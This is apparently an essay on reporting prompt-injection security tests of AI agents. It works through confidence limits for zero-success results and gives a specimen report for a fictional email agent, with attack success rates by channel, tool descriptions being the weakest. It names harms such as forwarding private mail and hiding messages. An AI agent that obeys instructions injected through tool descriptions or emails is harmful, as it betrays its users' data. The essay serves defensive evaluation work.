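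A report should give the counts behind its percentages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observes that developers usually highlight the best score in bold, without necessarily checking whether its lead is statistically significant. Counts let readers make a rough check, and they sometimes reveal what a percentage measures. For example, 3.7% of 129 scenarios is 4.8, which isn't a whole number, so Opus 5's 3.7% is probably a share of something else, such as individual attempts.

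### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can show

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose attacks succeed in a share *p* of all scenarios like the ones in the test. If the 129 scenarios are independent of each other, the chance that none of them produces a success is

(1 − *p*)^129

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^129 = 0.05

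*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

If the true attack success rate were higher than 2.3%, a test with no successful attacks would happen less than one time in twenty. For large tests, dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same limit. A tester needs 299 scenarios without a successful attack to bring the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

Testers can't justify a smaller limit on the attack success rate by repeating attempts on the same scenarios. Ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios make 1,290 attempts, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.23%. But suppose attacks always work in 2% of scenarios and never in the others. A random set of 129 would include none of the vulnerable scenarios about 7% of the time. The test would then find nothing, even with a thousand attempts at each scenario, and the 0.23% limit would be far below the true rate of 2%.

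Extra attempts are still useful because they can reveal attacks that work only occasionally. The 2.3% limit is then the highest plausible share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed.

How much information the extra attempts add depends on whether results vary mostly between scenarios or between attempts at the same one. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes a method for separating the two kinds of variation. But if no attack succeeds, there is no variation to separate, so it is safer to count only the scenarios. It is also safer to count near-copies of a scenario as one. If a tester made 129 scenarios by changing the names in 20 templates, the safer count is 20 and the limit is 14%.

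The limit also covers only attacks like those in the test. NIST distinguishes a model's performance on the items in a benchmark from its expected performance on the wider set of similar items. The 2.3% limit applies to the wider set only if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of it, and it doesn't cover attacks through other channels. None of the 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 through tool outputs succeeded, which gives a limit of 0.7%, or somewhat more because many of the attacks shared a task or a goal. The same text succeeded 29.4% of the time when it was placed in tool descriptions.

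An adaptive attacker doesn't pick scenarios at random. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack the earlier Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of its training. Zero successful attacks would be more impressive against professionals, but the implied limit on the attack success rate would still apply only to attackers with similar skill and the same budget.

### Who paid, and when the result expires

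Amironesei and Dunietz include an optional field for outside tests, where a developer can name the testers and describe their access. Their funding field covers money for developing the model, so it wouldn't show who paid for the test. The report should also disclose how many rounds of testing the maker bought and whether the maker could stop publication. Otherwise, the maker could publish only its best result.

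For fast-changing products, three months is a reasonable time to treat a result as valid. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 were less than eleven weeks apart, and NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target". A result should expire sooner after events such as a new model, a change to the safeguards, a new tool or permission, or a published attack that works on the product.

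### A specimen report for an email agent

Pigeonhole 4.1 is a fictional email agent. A grader sends it 400 known attacks by email, once each, with its safeguards on. Four succeed, so it scores 99 out of 100 and gets an A. A one-page report on the same agent might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Letter grade from the fixed suite** | **A** |
| Product | Pigeonhole 4.1, default settings, model version of 2 November 2026 |
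| Permissions | Reads mail, attachments and the calendar; sends mail; uses tools that the user adds. Asks before writing to a new address, which testers counted as a blocked attack |
| Channels tested | Emails, attachments, tool descriptions |
| Channels not tested | Calendar entries, images, memory, messages from other agents |
| Attacker | Two professional testers with a search program, for ten working days. They had a bought copy and saw its replies and actions, but not its code or filter scores. Budget of $3,600 for running the agent |
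| Fixed attacks | 4 of 400 succeeded (1%), by email only |
| Adaptive attacks | See the next table |
| Results by harm (tool descriptions, 100 attempts) | Hid or relabelled a message in 18 of 20 scenarios; wrote to the user's contacts in 11 of 20; forwarded private mail to a stranger in 4 of 20 |
| Useful work | 184 of 200 ordinary tasks completed without safeguards, 172 with them |
| False alarms | 6 of 1,000 harmless emails blocked |
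| Uncertainty (95% intervals) | All attacks through tool descriptions: 42% to 67%. Forwarding private mail: 8% to 42% |
| Tester and payer | An outside laboratory. The maker paid for one round and could not stop publication |
| Dates | Tested 9 to 20 November 2026. Expires 20 February 2027, or when the model, safeguards, tools or permissions change, or someone publishes an attack that works |

For each channel, the adaptive results show how many of the 60 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. In a first round, the testers found that tool descriptions were the weakest channel. They then ran a new set of scenarios to get the figures below.

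| Channel | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 100 attempts, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1 (2%) | 4 (7%) | 9 (15%) | 21 (35%) |
| Attachments | 2 (3%) | 5 (8%) | 11 (18%) | 24 (40%) |
| Tool descriptions | 12 (20%) | 21 (35%) | 33 (55%) | 36 (60%) |

The A is correct for the 400 fixed attacks it is based on, but it doesn't show that a skilled attacker could get in through tool descriptions more than half the time. Pooling the fixed and adaptive results wouldn't show this either. With safeguards on and 100 attempts, the adaptive attacks succeeded in 53 of 180 scenarios. Adding the fixed attacks makes 57 successes in 580, or 9.8%, which would still be an A if the grade allowed a rate of up to 10%.

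The page gives a buyer details to act on that the letter grade leaves out. For example, a company could stop its staff from adding outside tools, which would leave attachments as the weakest tested channel, at 18%. The testers got the agent to forward private mail in only 4 of 20 scenarios, but that result depends partly on users reading the agent's requests for approval. A company whose staff tend to click "yes" without reading should expect a higher rate.

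### Cost, secrecy and comparison

Thorough testing is expensive. Pigeonhole's adaptive tests need up to 36,000 runs, because there are three channels with 60 scenarios each, 100 attempts per scenario, and two settings for the safeguards. That many runs would cost $3,600 at ten cents each, or $54,000 at $1.50 each, the typical limit in INFUSE, before paying the testers. A small company might not be able to afford that every three months.

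But about half of the fields take almost no effort to fill in, because whoever runs a test already knows the product, the permissions, the channels, the attacker, the date and who is paying. A company that can afford only 50 attacks through one channel can say so, and its report will still be more useful than a letter grade. It could also run a few attacks through each of the other channels, which might reveal a serious weakness in one of them.

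Disclosure is a harder problem, because a table like Pigeonhole's shows attackers where to start. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) includes a question about which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. The table gives attackers little help against an agent on sale, since anyone who buys a copy can find its weakest channel in a few trials, but it could save them real effort against a private agent.

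Testers can make a report less useful to attackers by publishing rates but never the text of attacks or the settings of filters. They can also give the maker a fixed period, such as 30 days, to repair a weakness before they publish the report. The period should be the same whatever the testers find, because otherwise a delay would signal a weakness to attackers, as the disappearance of a website's security seal can. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to contain less than those for customers, so the maker of a private agent could show the full table only to customers. The public would then have to trust the summary. That is a loss, but I think it is a smaller one than helping someone break into a hospital's agent.

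Tailored attacks also make products harder to compare. If testers attack one agent with clever emails and another with clever tool descriptions, the difference in attack success rates may reflect the attacks rather than the agents' security. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) goes further and proposes assessments customised to each organisation's needs. Such assessments suit a hospital checking its own agent but are less helpful to a buyer choosing between five products.

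UL 687 suggests a way around this. Testers can attack each safe however they think will work, but every safe with the same rating has faced the same class of tools for the same number of minutes. Graders of agents could likewise fix the attackers' hours, attempts, access and goals, and let them choose the wording. Some teams will still be more skilled than others, so each team could also attack a reference agent that never changes, to measure the difference. If one team breaks the reference agent in 40% of scenarios and another in 10%, readers know not to treat their other results as equivalent. The fixed attacks remain useful as a second comparison, provided nobody mistakes them for the main result.

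### A short form for busy buyers

Most buyers won't read a page of tables, and some of the people who rely on test results aren't technical. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting and regulatory compliance. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that long documents can overwhelm readers and suggest different versions for different audiences.

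The short version can still be a letter if its main conditions stay attached. It should give the grade for the weakest channel tested, the attacker, the date and the channels nobody tested. Suppose a D covers attack success rates above 40% and up to 60%. Pigeonhole's short form would then be:

> The agent received a D for its resistance to attacks through tool descriptions. The attackers were two professionals who had a bought copy of the agent and 100 attempts per scenario. The agent's safeguards were on. The test took place in November 2026, and the grade expires on 20 February 2027. The test did not cover attacks through calendar entries, images, memory or other agents.

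A buyer can read this in a few seconds, and it would probably lead them to ask about tool descriptions first. The letter is still approximate because the interval of 42% to 67% extends into the F range. A company that blocks outside tools could instead use the grade for the next weakest channel, which would be a B if B covered rates up to 25%.

If a grade depends on the weakest channel tested, a maker can avoid a low grade by not testing the channel where its agent is weak. Pigeonhole would have received a B instead of a D if its maker had left out tool descriptions. Listing the untested channels reveals the omission, but many readers will look only at the letter. A grader could therefore withhold the letter until the maker has tested a minimum set of channels, including every channel that outsiders can use to reach the agent in its default settings. It could also allow its logo to appear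 only with the full short form, so that a maker couldn't advertise the letter alone.
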